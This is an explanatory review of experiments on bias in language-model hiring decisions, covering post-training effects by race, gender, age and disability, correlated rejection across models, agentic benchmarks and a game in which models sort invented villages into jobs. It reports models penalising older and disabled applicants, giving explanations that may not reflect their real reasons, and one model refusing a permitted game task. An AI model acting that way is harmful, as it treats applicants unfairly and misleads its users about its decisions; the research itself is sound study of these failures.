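To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo 3, from the research institute AI2. It was the only model family in their experiment with fully public training data. They used other language models to classify 110,295 safety conversations, about 5% of a large post-training dataset, and checked samples against human judgements.

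Gender came up in 5.8% of the conversations, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. Conversations about how people perceive or treat a group covered disability 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

A model that has seen fewer examples of equal treatment for disabled people might well treat them less favourably. But the evidence is a correlation across three groups in one dataset, and the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on different data. The order of the groups also does not fully fit this explanation. Race came up more often than gender in both narrower categories, but women had a larger advantage than Black candidates across the models.

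The researchers also looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. They changed one label on the first candidate, such as "non-disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far the activations moved towards the answer "1", which would select that candidate. When they compared the base and post-trained versions, they found that post-training shifted the label's effect at the final layer by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

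The final layer feeds directly into the choice of answer, so this measurement largely repeats the behavioural result. The earlier layers add some information, because the groups' shifts were all close to zero there and separated only in deeper layers. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was positive but smaller than those for the other two groups, and it was also the lowest in a smaller Olmo model and in Qwen2.5-72B.

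### Names and graduation years

Bone and colleagues took their ten pairs of base and post-trained models from ten developers. They wrote ten prompts for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each prompt briefly described a vacancy and two applicants, giving each applicant's job title, degree, school, graduation year and skills. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age (35 or under, or 45 or over), and kept the other applicant the same. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten times with the applicants in each order.

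The table shows the callback gaps in percentage points, averaged over the ten models.

| Comparison | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White names ahead by 0.3 | Black names ahead by 1.2 |
| Gender | Women ahead by 2.0 | Women ahead by 3.1 |
| Age | Younger applicants ahead by 2.1 | Younger applicants ahead by 5.7 |

Two of the ten models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, accounted for almost all of the change for race. Their base versions favoured White names by 7.1 and 6.5 points. After post-training, Gemma favoured White names by 0.2 points and Granite favoured Black names by 1.0. The average change across the other eight models was close to zero, so post-training had mainly removed a preference for White names from two models rather than making all ten favour Black names.

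Nemotron Nano 3 also had a large effect on the gender result. Its preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without this model, the average change fell from 1.1 points to 0.5 but remained significant.

The change for age was much more consistent. The penalty on older applicants grew in eight of the ten models, and every post-trained version significantly favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

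### Why the results for race differ

The average changes in the two experiments are similar. For evenly matched candidates, the change that Wang and colleagues found for race amounts to about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the experiment by Bone and colleagues. The results differ in how many models share the change.

The way the experiments signalled race may explain much of it. A model that reads the label "Black" does not have to infer race, whereas GPT-5.2 often failed to connect distinctively Black names with race when Tonneau and colleagues asked it to guess. A label may also resemble post-training conversations about fair treatment more closely than a name does. Few American résumés state the applicant's race, so the results for names are probably a better guide to ordinary screening. The results for labels would matter more if an employer gave the model applicants' answers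 to a diversity form.

The choice of models may matter too. Wang and colleagues' ten matched pairs came from only three developers, and five of the pairs were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so an effect of one developer's post-training could look like a general one. The experiments also used different jobs and applicants. Wang and colleagues included occupations that do not require a degree and wrote full résumés with work histories.

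Olmo 3 appears in both experiments, which allows a closer comparison. Post-training removed a 2.0-point lead for Black applicants when names indicated race, but it shifted the model's activations in favour of Black candidates when labels did. The two teams may have used slightly different releases, but the difference in cues or résumés seems a likelier cause of the conflicting results. Neither team tested this by trying both cues on the same applicants.

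### The penalty on older applicants

AI2 also publishes intermediate versions of Olmo, so Bone and colleagues could track the age gap through post-training. Younger applicants led by 5.1 points in the base model and by 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The lead was 9.4 points after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 9.3 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the model's response to qualifications. These results come from one model and do not show which examples caused the change.

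The short profiles may exaggerate the penalty. They gave one job title and no career history, so a project engineer who graduated in 1999 looked like someone who had taken twenty years longer to reach the same position as a recent graduate. A model might respond to this apparent lack of progress as well as to age. An employer using such a model would still be treating applicants differently because of a sign of their age, but a full work history might reduce the difference.

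Asking models for their opinions would not have revealed the penalty. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. All ten rejected the claim that hiring younger workers is more beneficial, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. The two experiments used different sets of models, but their contrasting results are a reason to test models' decisions instead of their stated attitudes.

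### Disclosing a disability

Wang and colleagues found a much smaller disability penalty in models than experiments have found in human employers. The models selected disabled applicants 6% less often than others, while a review they cite found that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses in correspondence experiments. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because an employer can respond to both applicants or to neither, while the models had to pick one.

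The penalty for disclosing a disability looks far more consistent when the candidates are otherwise identical. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), Kamruzzaman and Kim asked five models to choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. In all 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability.

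Declining to answer the disability question did not protect applicants. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose applicants who declined more often than those who reported a disability, but GPT-4o-mini chose them less often. The prompt contained a long definition of disability, listing conditions from migraine to substance use disorder, which made the subject prominent.

When asked for reasons, the models often assumed that a disabled employee would need accommodations or adapt less easily. In one answer, Mistral wrote that a candidate without a disability might be "more confident and self-assured". These explanations show which stereotypes a model can produce, but the model may have written them to fit a choice it made for other reasons.

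### Stereotypes from pretraining

Other evidence places the origin of bias much earlier. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotypes in more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills. It then changed little, even during post-training.

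The models tended to favour stereotypes whose words often appeared together in the training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining and cannot rely on post-training.

This does not contradict the hiring experiments, because a model that prefers stereotyped sentences need not make stereotyped hiring decisions. Post-training could change how the model uses a group label in a decision without removing the association between the group and a trait. The hiring advantages for women and Black candidates would also be hard to explain as a direct result of stereotypes that mostly disfavour them.

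Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for associations of this kind inside three small models from 2024. They recorded the models' activations on statements by experts and by beginners, and took the difference between the averages as a direction representing expertise. Adding this direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised its hiring rate from about 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%.

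The researchers then changed the names on 111 résumés for an IT job and found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. The rates for the four groups ranged from 47% to 50% in Gemma-2-2B, from 77% to 80% in Gemma-2-9B and from 95% to 96% in Llama-3-8B. For Gemma-2-2B, each rate had a margin of error of about nine points, so the test could easily have missed a gap of two or three points.

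Fuentes and Mueller argue that models can hold biased representations of competence without showing them in their behaviour. Their evidence comes mainly from a different task, in which users stated their race, gender or income and asked for professional advice. In the hiring task, the expertise scores did not differ significantly by race or gender either.

### Rejected by nine models out of ten

If many employers use models with the same preferences, an applicant whom one model rejects may have little chance elsewhere. Discrimination varied widely among the human employers that Kline and colleagues studied, so an applicant could escape some of it by applying to another company.

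Bone and colleagues measured this risk as systemic exclusion. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than the applicant. If each model were equally likely to prefer either person, independently of the others, this would happen to about 1% of applicants:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

If the models agreed completely, the rate would be about 50%. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

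The researchers separated two kinds of agreement between models behind this increase. They first averaged each applicant's selection rate over the eight combinations of race, sex and age, so that applicants' averages differed only because of the rest of the application. The correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377 after post-training. They then compared how each model's choices changed with the applicant's demographic group, and the correlation between these changes rose by only 0.092. Most of the increase in exclusion therefore came from agreement about something other than demographics.

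Qualifications most likely explain why the models make similar decisions. Measures of how well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Demographics explained 1.5% and 1.6%, respectively. But most of the variation remained unexplained, so the models may also share preferences that have little to do with merit.

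Models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the models' ratings with their own. Models that differed from the human rating tended to differ in the same direction. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

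Qualifications cannot explain the differences in exclusion between demographic groups, because Bone and colleagues used the same applicants in every group and changed only their names and graduation years. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% for the least excluded group to 21.7% for the most excluded. Age accounted for most of this range, with average rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

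Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates fell from about 2.9 to 1.8 because exclusion also rose steeply for the groups that the models favoured.

The level of exclusion is harder to interpret than the change in it. Each applicant competed for one vacancy against one rival, so an applicant who lost ten times to the same strong rival was not rejected for ten different jobs. The level also depends on how exclusion is defined. When the models rated applicants from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% in every group for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained ones.

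Kim and colleagues used a definition closer to a real job search. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. That figure would have been 75% if every firm had used the same model, and 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Using different models helps a great deal, but much less than independent decisions would. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* studied real applicants assessed by one vendor's software and also found more systemic rejection than chance would produce.

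Systemic exclusion from interviews does not necessarily reduce the number of people hired, since firms still have vacancies to fill. In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers. But submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

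## What changes when the model acts as an agent and learns from its hires?

In most of the experiments described so far, the model judges an application once and keeps no record of it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools and the results of earlier steps. A hiring agent could write arguments for and against a candidate, request a reference before deciding, keep a record of whom it recommended and later receive data on how those people performed.

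Each of these abilities could create or remove a difference between groups. Deliberation might correct a first impression or only justify it. An agent that asks for references more often from one group adds a step for those applicants, even if it then treats everyone alike. An agent with memory and feedback can draw conclusions about a group from its own past decisions.

Small differences can also accumulate. If a group's impact ratio is 0.95 at each of five successive steps, the ratio for the whole process is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The process then fails the four-fifths rule although every step passes it.

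### Deliberation and requests for information

Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench, the audit with six names per profile, to test the effects of deliberation and of asking for more information. Apart from the name, its 24 hiring profiles gave no sign of age, sex or origin. Some applicants were clearly strong and some clearly weak, but the largest group was borderline. Five versions of the prompt differed in what they asked the model to do first.

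| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide directly |
| Length control | Use only the profile and apply the criteria uniformly |
| Reasoning | Reason step by step about qualifications, risks and fit |
| Panel | Simulate an advocate and a sceptical reviewer who reach a consensus |
| Information request | Say whether one more item, such as a reference check, is needed, then decide provisionally |

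The length control is about as long as the reasoning instruction, so prompt length cannot explain a difference between the two. But it is an imperfect control because it tells the model to apply criteria uniformly, which is also a mild request for fairness.

Every condition in AgentFairBench is a single model call. In the panel condition, one model plays both speakers, and in the information condition, requested references are never supplied. The reply contains only the decision, the score and, where relevant, the request, so nobody can check how much the model deliberated. The benchmark therefore tests whether instructions typical of agents change a one-off decision, not how a working agent behaves.

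The models were Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. They made 7,909 decisions across the hiring tests and similar tests in lending and medical triage. In hiring, Haiku and Llama were tested in all five conditions, while Sonnet and Fable were tested only in the direct and panel conditions.

The four hiring results that stayed significant after correction were Sonnet's and Llama's direct decisions and Sonnet's and Fable's panel decisions. The effects were small. The standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the random variation between repeated calls. The highest-scoring group averaged 1.44 to 2.67 points more than the lowest on the 100-point scale. White men's names scored lowest in all four cases.

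That direction is less certain than the existence of a difference, because the statistical test does not identify which group is responsible. Two of Haiku's results narrowly missed significance, with White men's names scoring lowest in one and Black men's names in the other. But when Morla and colleagues pooled the models' results, White men's names came last both on the original twelve profiles and on twelve written later by the same team. If every group were equally likely to come last, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of White men's names coming last both times.

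Each group had only five names, so the effect could also come from particular names. Human raters found the White men's names harder to pronounce than those of every other group except one, and a model might respond to something similar.

Sonnet's direct decisions were the only ones to fail the four-fifths rule. It advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. It judged 24 profiles twice under each name, so these rates represent 24 and 31 yeses out of 48.

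Morla and colleagues predicted that disparities would grow as the prompt asked for more agent-like behaviour, but found no such pattern. Fable showed a detectable group difference only with the panel, Llama only without it, Sonnet in both conditions, and Haiku in neither. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

Requests for more information showed no clear difference between groups either. Haiku requested it in 10 of 60 calls (16.7%) for applicants with Black women's names and 5 of 60 (8.3%) for those with White women's names. With six groups, differences this large easily arise by chance. Llama requested information much more often, in 42% to 50% of calls, also with no detectable difference between groups.

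An agent that received the reference could behave differently, since the reference might describe men and women differently. Measuring this requires a tool that returns a result, which Morla and colleagues plan for a later version. They also cite simulations of credit scoring in which a bias emerged from several agents working together and could not be traced to any one of them. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) examines résumé screening by two agents and who gets access through it. An auditor looking for uninstructed bias in such a system would need to send matched applicants through the whole procedure and compare groups at each step.

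### A hiring game with invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and feedback more directly, using a hiring game based on earlier experiments with people. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one vacancy by choosing among four applicants, one from each village. It knows only which village each applicant comes from.

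The vacancies come from 20 occupations, grouped into four types by the warmth and competence that people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, and janitors and dishwashers rank low on both. Lawyers and bankers rank high only on competence, and childcare aides and receptionists only on warmth.

After each choice, the model is told whether the person was a good fit. Each good hire earns one point, and the model is instructed to make as many good hires as possible. In the main experiment, every applicant has a 0.9 probability of success, whatever the village or job, but the model is not told this. Earlier rounds remain in its prompt, so it can learn from them without any change to its parameters.

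The theory behind the game comes from psychology. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can come to see differences between identical groups because they explore too little. Someone who has had a good experience with one group has a reason to return to it, and may never learn that the others are just as good.

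### Measuring how far the groups are sorted

Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index. For each group, let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the shares of its hires that went to the four types of job. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the group is spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

An even spread over four types gives an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The index is the shortfall from this maximum, averaged over the groups and over repeated games:

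stratification index = 2 − average *H*

Suppose all the Tufa become doctors or teachers, all the Aima lawyers or bankers, all the Reku childcare aides or receptionists, and all the Weki janitors or dishwashers. Each group then has a share of 1 in one job type and 0 in the other three, so its entropy is zero and the index is 2 bits. If each group instead divided its hires equally between two types, both its entropy and the index would be 1 bit. If each group's hires were spread evenly across all four types, the index would be zero.

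Random assignment gives an index of about 0.25 instead of zero because each group gets only about ten hires in a game, and ten random hires rarely divide evenly among four types of job.

The human players, who were American online workers and not professional recruiters, had an index of 0.84. The frontier models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest index, 1.83. If each group had one main type of job and its other hires were spread evenly over the remaining three, an index of 0.84 would mean that about 76% of a group's hires were in its main type. The share would be 90% for an index of 1.39 and 98% for 1.83.

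Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the researchers tested 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest. Within a family, newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly, although they did better on an established test for stereotypes in single answers. A developer who relied on that test would have expected them to sort the groups less strongly.

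Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a more agent-like set-up called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The tool assigned a group to the vacancy and returned the outcome, which the model saw before acting again. The sorting persisted, with indices of 1.11 and 1.42. This set-up is closer to a working agent than anything in AgentFairBench, although the tool only filled the vacancy.

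### How early luck becomes a lasting pattern

With a success rate of 90%, early hires in the game succeed much more often than they fail, although press accounts mostly give the example of a Tufa doctor who does badly, after which the player stops hiring Tufa as doctors. The first doctor might be a Tufa only because the model had to pick somebody. If that doctor succeeds, the Tufa have the only good record in medicine, and a model playing for points picks a Tufa again.

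A simple rule shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a player keeps choosing the same group for a type of job until someone fails, and each type comes up about ten times in a game. The first group keeps all ten jobs if its first nine hires succeed, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. In that case, the player never learns whether the other three groups would have done as well.

This rule does not fully explain o3's result. If o3 had chosen the first group for each type of job at random and stuck with it, some groups would hold two types and others none, and the index would average between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on how groups of different sizes are weighted. o3's index of 1.83 requires almost every type of job to have its own group. So o3 probably also tended to pick a different group for each new type of job, which would be a sensible way to explore, but it then kept those assignments.

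Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models sort more because they draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. A weaker model that ignored those outcomes and chose haphazardly would have a lower index, but its decisions would not be better reasoned.

### Did the models have preferences before the game began?

If the models already associated the village names with certain jobs, that would explain the sorting without any learning from experience. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave five models a single vacancy with no history, 20 times for each of the 20 occupations, and calculated the index over the 400 choices. It ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, depending on the model and on whether the prompt asked for reasoning, and was always below the 0.25 for random assignment. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models began without such associations.

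But chance produces much less unevenness in larger samples. Random choices would give an index of 0.25 in a game of 40 hires, but about 0.02 in a sample of 400. Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 0.234, Qwen 2.5 72B 0.190 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.142 when they answered without reasoning, so these models probably leaned towards certain groups for certain jobs. The leanings are far too weak to produce an index above 1 by themselves, but they could have influenced who got the first job of each type.

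A second check compares the jobs the same group gets in different games. The Tufa would get the same jobs every time if a model's existing associations determined the outcome, but their jobs would vary if early luck determined it. With invented groups, the jobs generally varied. Claude Sonnet 4 was again an exception when it answered without reasoning, and its groups got similar jobs from game to game.

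Wu and colleagues then replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones that Americans stereotypically associate with each group, such as medicine, cleaning, domestic work and computing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted these groups about as strongly as the villages, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52, but which group got which jobs was much more consistent between games. The models mostly reproduced existing stereotypes instead of developing new ones. This matters more for real applicants, because employers using the same model would all sort applicants similarly, whereas random early successes would favour different groups at different companies.

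### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues changed the model's settings, the game and the instructions. Most changes had limited effects. The table shows the stratification index where they report a figure. The resettlement rows show the average fall in the index.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate of 10%, Llama 4 Maverick | 1.23 without reasoning, 0.31 with it |
| Different success rate for each job, GPT-4o | 0.82 without reasoning, 0.60 with it |
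| Age, education or both (resettlement) | falls by 0.43, 0.59 and 0.70 |
| Hair colour, tattoo shape or both (resettlement) | falls by 0.25, 0.44 and 0.42 |
| Instructions and statements about fairness | some reductions, much smaller than with the bonus |
| Bonus for diversity | below random assignment for almost all models |

Lowering the success rate to 10% makes a player less likely to settle on the first group it tries. At that rate, GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning sorted less than random assignment would, but no other combination of model and reasoning setting did. Llama 4 Maverick still sorted strongly, with an index of 1.23. One success among many failures still gives a group the best record, and a model that compares records may keep hiring from that group.

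Employers cannot choose how often their hires succeed, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o what share of the population could do each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as success rates. With these rates, GPT-4o sorted more than it had with a 10% success rate, but less than with a 90% rate.

In the test with extra information, the model placed refugees in Canadian cities. The refugees came from four very small ethnic groups in Russia and neighbouring regions, which the researchers chose because models were unlikely to have stereotypes about them. Adding each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group more than adding hair colour and tattoo shape did. But the irrelevant details still produced more than half of that reduction, so much of it may come from giving the model something else that varies between candidates.

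The index measures only ethnic sorting, so a model that stopped assigning people by ethnicity and started assigning them by age would appear to have improved, even though age is also a protected characteristic in hiring.

Three of the changes to the prompt appealed to values. One added "Try to be fair in your decisions", another described the model as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and a third said that the town valued diversity. These changes sometimes helped, but much less than the bonus did. With the second change, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play.

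The bonus paid the model for hiring different groups into the same type of job. Its size was

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that type of job)

The first Tufa hired into a type of job therefore earned a bonus of 1, the second earned 1/2, and the third earned 1/3. Almost every model except Gemini then had a lower index than both random assignment and people who received the same offer. A model can do better than random assignment by rotating the groups.

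Unlike the appeals to fairness, this changed the scoring, which helps explain why it worked so well. Suppose each type of job comes up ten times. Giving all ten jobs to one group earns a bonus of about 2.9 points, or 11.7 over the whole game. Dividing them as evenly as possible among four groups earns 6.7 per type, or 26.7 over the game. The expected reward for successful hires is 36 either way, so sorting now loses 15 points out of a possible 63.

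The models' response to this large bonus shows that they can follow a new objective, but it does not show that they have become less prone to generalise. If groups really differed in their suitability for certain jobs, the bonus would also lead to worse hires, as Wu and colleagues found when they built such differences into the game. With real ethnic groups, the bonus would make an applicant's ethnicity a factor in each decision, which would itself involve disparate treatment.

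### Is sorting a mistake, and is it discrimination?

Sorting does not hurt the employer in the main game, because every applicant has the same chance of success and any set of choices yields 36 good hires on average. The players are not told this, but a model that returns to a group with a good record is not lowering its expected score, so calling the behaviour irrational goes too far. Sorting does harm applicants, who lose access to certain jobs because of what happened to somebody else from their village.

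Wu and colleagues tried to show that poor exploration could also hurt the employer. They gave each group a success rate of 0.90 in one type of job, 0.85 in another, 0.80 in a third and 0.75 in a fourth. Always choosing the best group for each job would yield 36 good hires in 40 rounds, compared with 33 from random choices. After the game, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than a random guess. Extending the game to 80 rounds did not help.

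But almost any player would have failed at this task. There are 16 combinations of group and type of job, so 40 rounds allow two or three tries of each, and 80 rounds allow five. Telling a success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.75 with reasonable confidence takes about a hundred tries of each. The models' wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that they explore badly, although a careful player would have said that it didn't know.

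The stratification index also differs from the measures used in résumé audits because it does not measure how many jobs each group gets. In a perfectly sorted game with ten vacancies of each type, every group gets ten of the 40 jobs, so the overall impact ratio is 1. If a model gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa, the index would be zero because they would be spread evenly over the types of job. Separate selection rates for each type of job would reveal both patterns.

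Whether the sorting counts as uninstructed bias depends on how one reads the prompt. The prompt never tells the model to treat the villages differently. But the applicants differ only by village, the model must choose one of them, and the instructions mention that jobs may require different skills. A player could reasonably conclude that the goal is to learn which village suits which job. The prompt is therefore closer to a hint than the neutral prompts in most résumé audits are. A real application would also give the model much more information about each applicant.

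### Learning from hires at a real company

A real employer also waits months to find out whether a new hire is any good, and never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this problem with data from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with two statistical algorithms, not language models, that chose whom to interview and updated their predictions as hiring results came in.

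The first algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second also favored applicants whose predictions were less certain, because interviewing them would provide more information. If two applicants had the same predicted chance, it chose the one with the less certain prediction.

| Who selects | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewees eventually hired |
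|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm that only exploits | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm that also explores | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the algorithms selected some applicants whom the company had never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the results for these people from those of similar applicants who did get an interview.

The comparison supports the idea that a system learning only from its past successes can exclude groups with a short record, even if it keeps updating. The exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the other algorithm's, but still much higher than the recruiters'.

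The second algorithm favors candidates who would give it more information, whereas the bonus in the hiring game rewards group membership. It selected larger shares of Black, Hispanic and female candidates for interviews than the recruiters did, even when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from its data. A language model that only reads its own hiring record does not calculate uncertainty in a comparable way unless someone builds that calculation into the system around it.

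## How does uninstructed bias compare with instructed bias?

Instructions can change a language model's hiring decisions far more than an applicant's name usually does. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the models released since 2024 either showed no clear gender gap or advanced women 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points more often than men. In another experiment, when job adverts specified a man or a woman, one model chose an applicant of that gender almost nine times out of ten. The effects of weaker instructions, such as a remark about company culture or a memo from management, vary widely between models.

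The distinction between instructed and uninstructed bias differs from the one between explicit and implicit bias. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, call bias explicit when a model expresses it openly and implicit when it appears only in the model's associations, wording or decisions. A model can follow an instruction to reject women without writing anything prejudiced, so instructed bias can be implicit too.

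### Hints in job adverts and company descriptions

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested whether the wording of a job advert changes how models treat different groups. They prepared two versions of each of 20 job adverts, keeping the job title the same. The inclusive version promised equal opportunity and welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds. The other used what they call coded exclusion, with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Such phrases can signal a preference for people of the same class and race as existing staff.

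Six small models with downloadable weights rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt included the candidate's race but no other background.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Lead over White candidates, inclusive | Lead over White candidates, exclusionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | | |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
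| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

The exclusionary wording lowered every group's score, by 1.00 point for White candidates and by 1.57 to 2.20 points for the others. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty on non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, and the exclusionary wording only narrowed the other groups' lead. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under the exclusionary wording.

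Both versions of the advert contain hints, and the experiment had no neutral advert for comparison. Non-White candidates' lead of more than a point under inclusive wording could therefore be a response to that wording, or the models might have favoured them anyway. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the effect was probably enlarged because the profiles contained almost no information except race. An, Huang and colleagues used full résumés and found much the same pattern in GPT-3.5's scores whether or not the advert included an equal opportunity statement.

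The task also differs from screening, because the models judged whether to recommend a job to a person, not a person to an employer. A careful human adviser might also hesitate to send a Black candidate to a company that wants new staff to "mirror" its long-standing culture. The lower scores could reflect such caution rather than a lower opinion of the candidate.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the effect of the racial label by removing it, but only in a second task, in which the models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job. Without a label, average interest fell from 8.18 under inclusive wording to 7.45 under exclusionary wording, a drop of 0.73 points. With a label, it fell by 0.68 points for White job seekers, 1.08 for Asian, 1.25 for Hispanic and 1.60 for Black job seekers. Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute any drop beyond 0.73 points to the label.

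In their averages, the wording that produced most of the extra drop differed by group. Compared with no label, the label "Black" raised interest by 0.30 points under inclusive wording and lowered it by 0.57 under exclusionary wording, so exclusionary wording clearly counted against Black job seekers in this task. For Hispanic and Asian job seekers, interest rose by 0.34 and 0.25 points under inclusive wording and fell by 0.18 and 0.10 under exclusionary wording, so they mainly lost an advantage that the inclusive wording had given them.

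For gender, the researchers compared adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" against adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Under the competitive wording, men averaged 6.85 and women 6.72, a lead of 0.13 points for men. Under the supportive wording, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11, a lead of 0.42 points for women. The jobs also differed. The competitive adverts were for posts such as senior sales strategist, and the supportive ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. A similar difference remained when the models saw the descriptions without the titles, and the titles alone had no significant effect.

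An employer might mean "competitive" only as a description of the job. Karvonen (2025), in *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, found that even ordinary company details can bias hiring decisions. With a generic prompt, the models showed no bias when only the names on résumés changed. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a company name, a location and text about its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever the rates differed, White and male applicants had the lower rates. Removing all text about diversity did not eliminate the gaps.

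In the comments on the post, Karvonen adds that telling the model the position was competitive, with interviews only for the top 10% of candidates, often raised the gap from about 2% to 10%. That statement does not mention any group. If it counts as a description of the job, uninstructed bias can be several times larger under a realistic prompt than under a bare one.

One reader suggested that the models imitate how they predict a particular company would hire. Karvonen found this plausible, but it does not obviously explain the effect of the line about the top 10%. The idea could be tested by looking for company names that reverse the gap. Another reader objected that the prompts barely described the job or its requirements, and Karvonen accepted this criticism as fair.

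### Assigned roles

Employers commonly tell a model to act as a recruiter. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested giving models more unusual roles, using 332,044 adverts from an Indian government job portal. For each advert, a model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", and was told nothing else about them.

The first test gave six small open models no special role. Women's share of the callbacks ranged from 1.4% in Ministral to 87.3% in Gemma. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models tend to favour men, but three of the six chose women more often. Some of the extreme results came from the order of the names. When the prompt listed the two candidates in the reverse order, Ministral chose the woman 99.9% of the time. Women's share of its callbacks averages about 51% over both orders, so its apparent preference for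 men was a preference for a position in the prompt.

Llama-3.1 chose women 41% of the time in either order, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used it to study roles. They gave it descriptions of personality traits or asked it to choose as a historical figure would. None of the personality descriptions told it to prefer men or women. The table shows some of the results, and the women's share covers only the cases in which the model made a choice.

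| Role | Women's share of callbacks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Disagreeable person | 11.0% | 64.0% |
| Conscientious person | 23.1% | 0.7% |
| Extraverted person | 43.8% | 0.8% |
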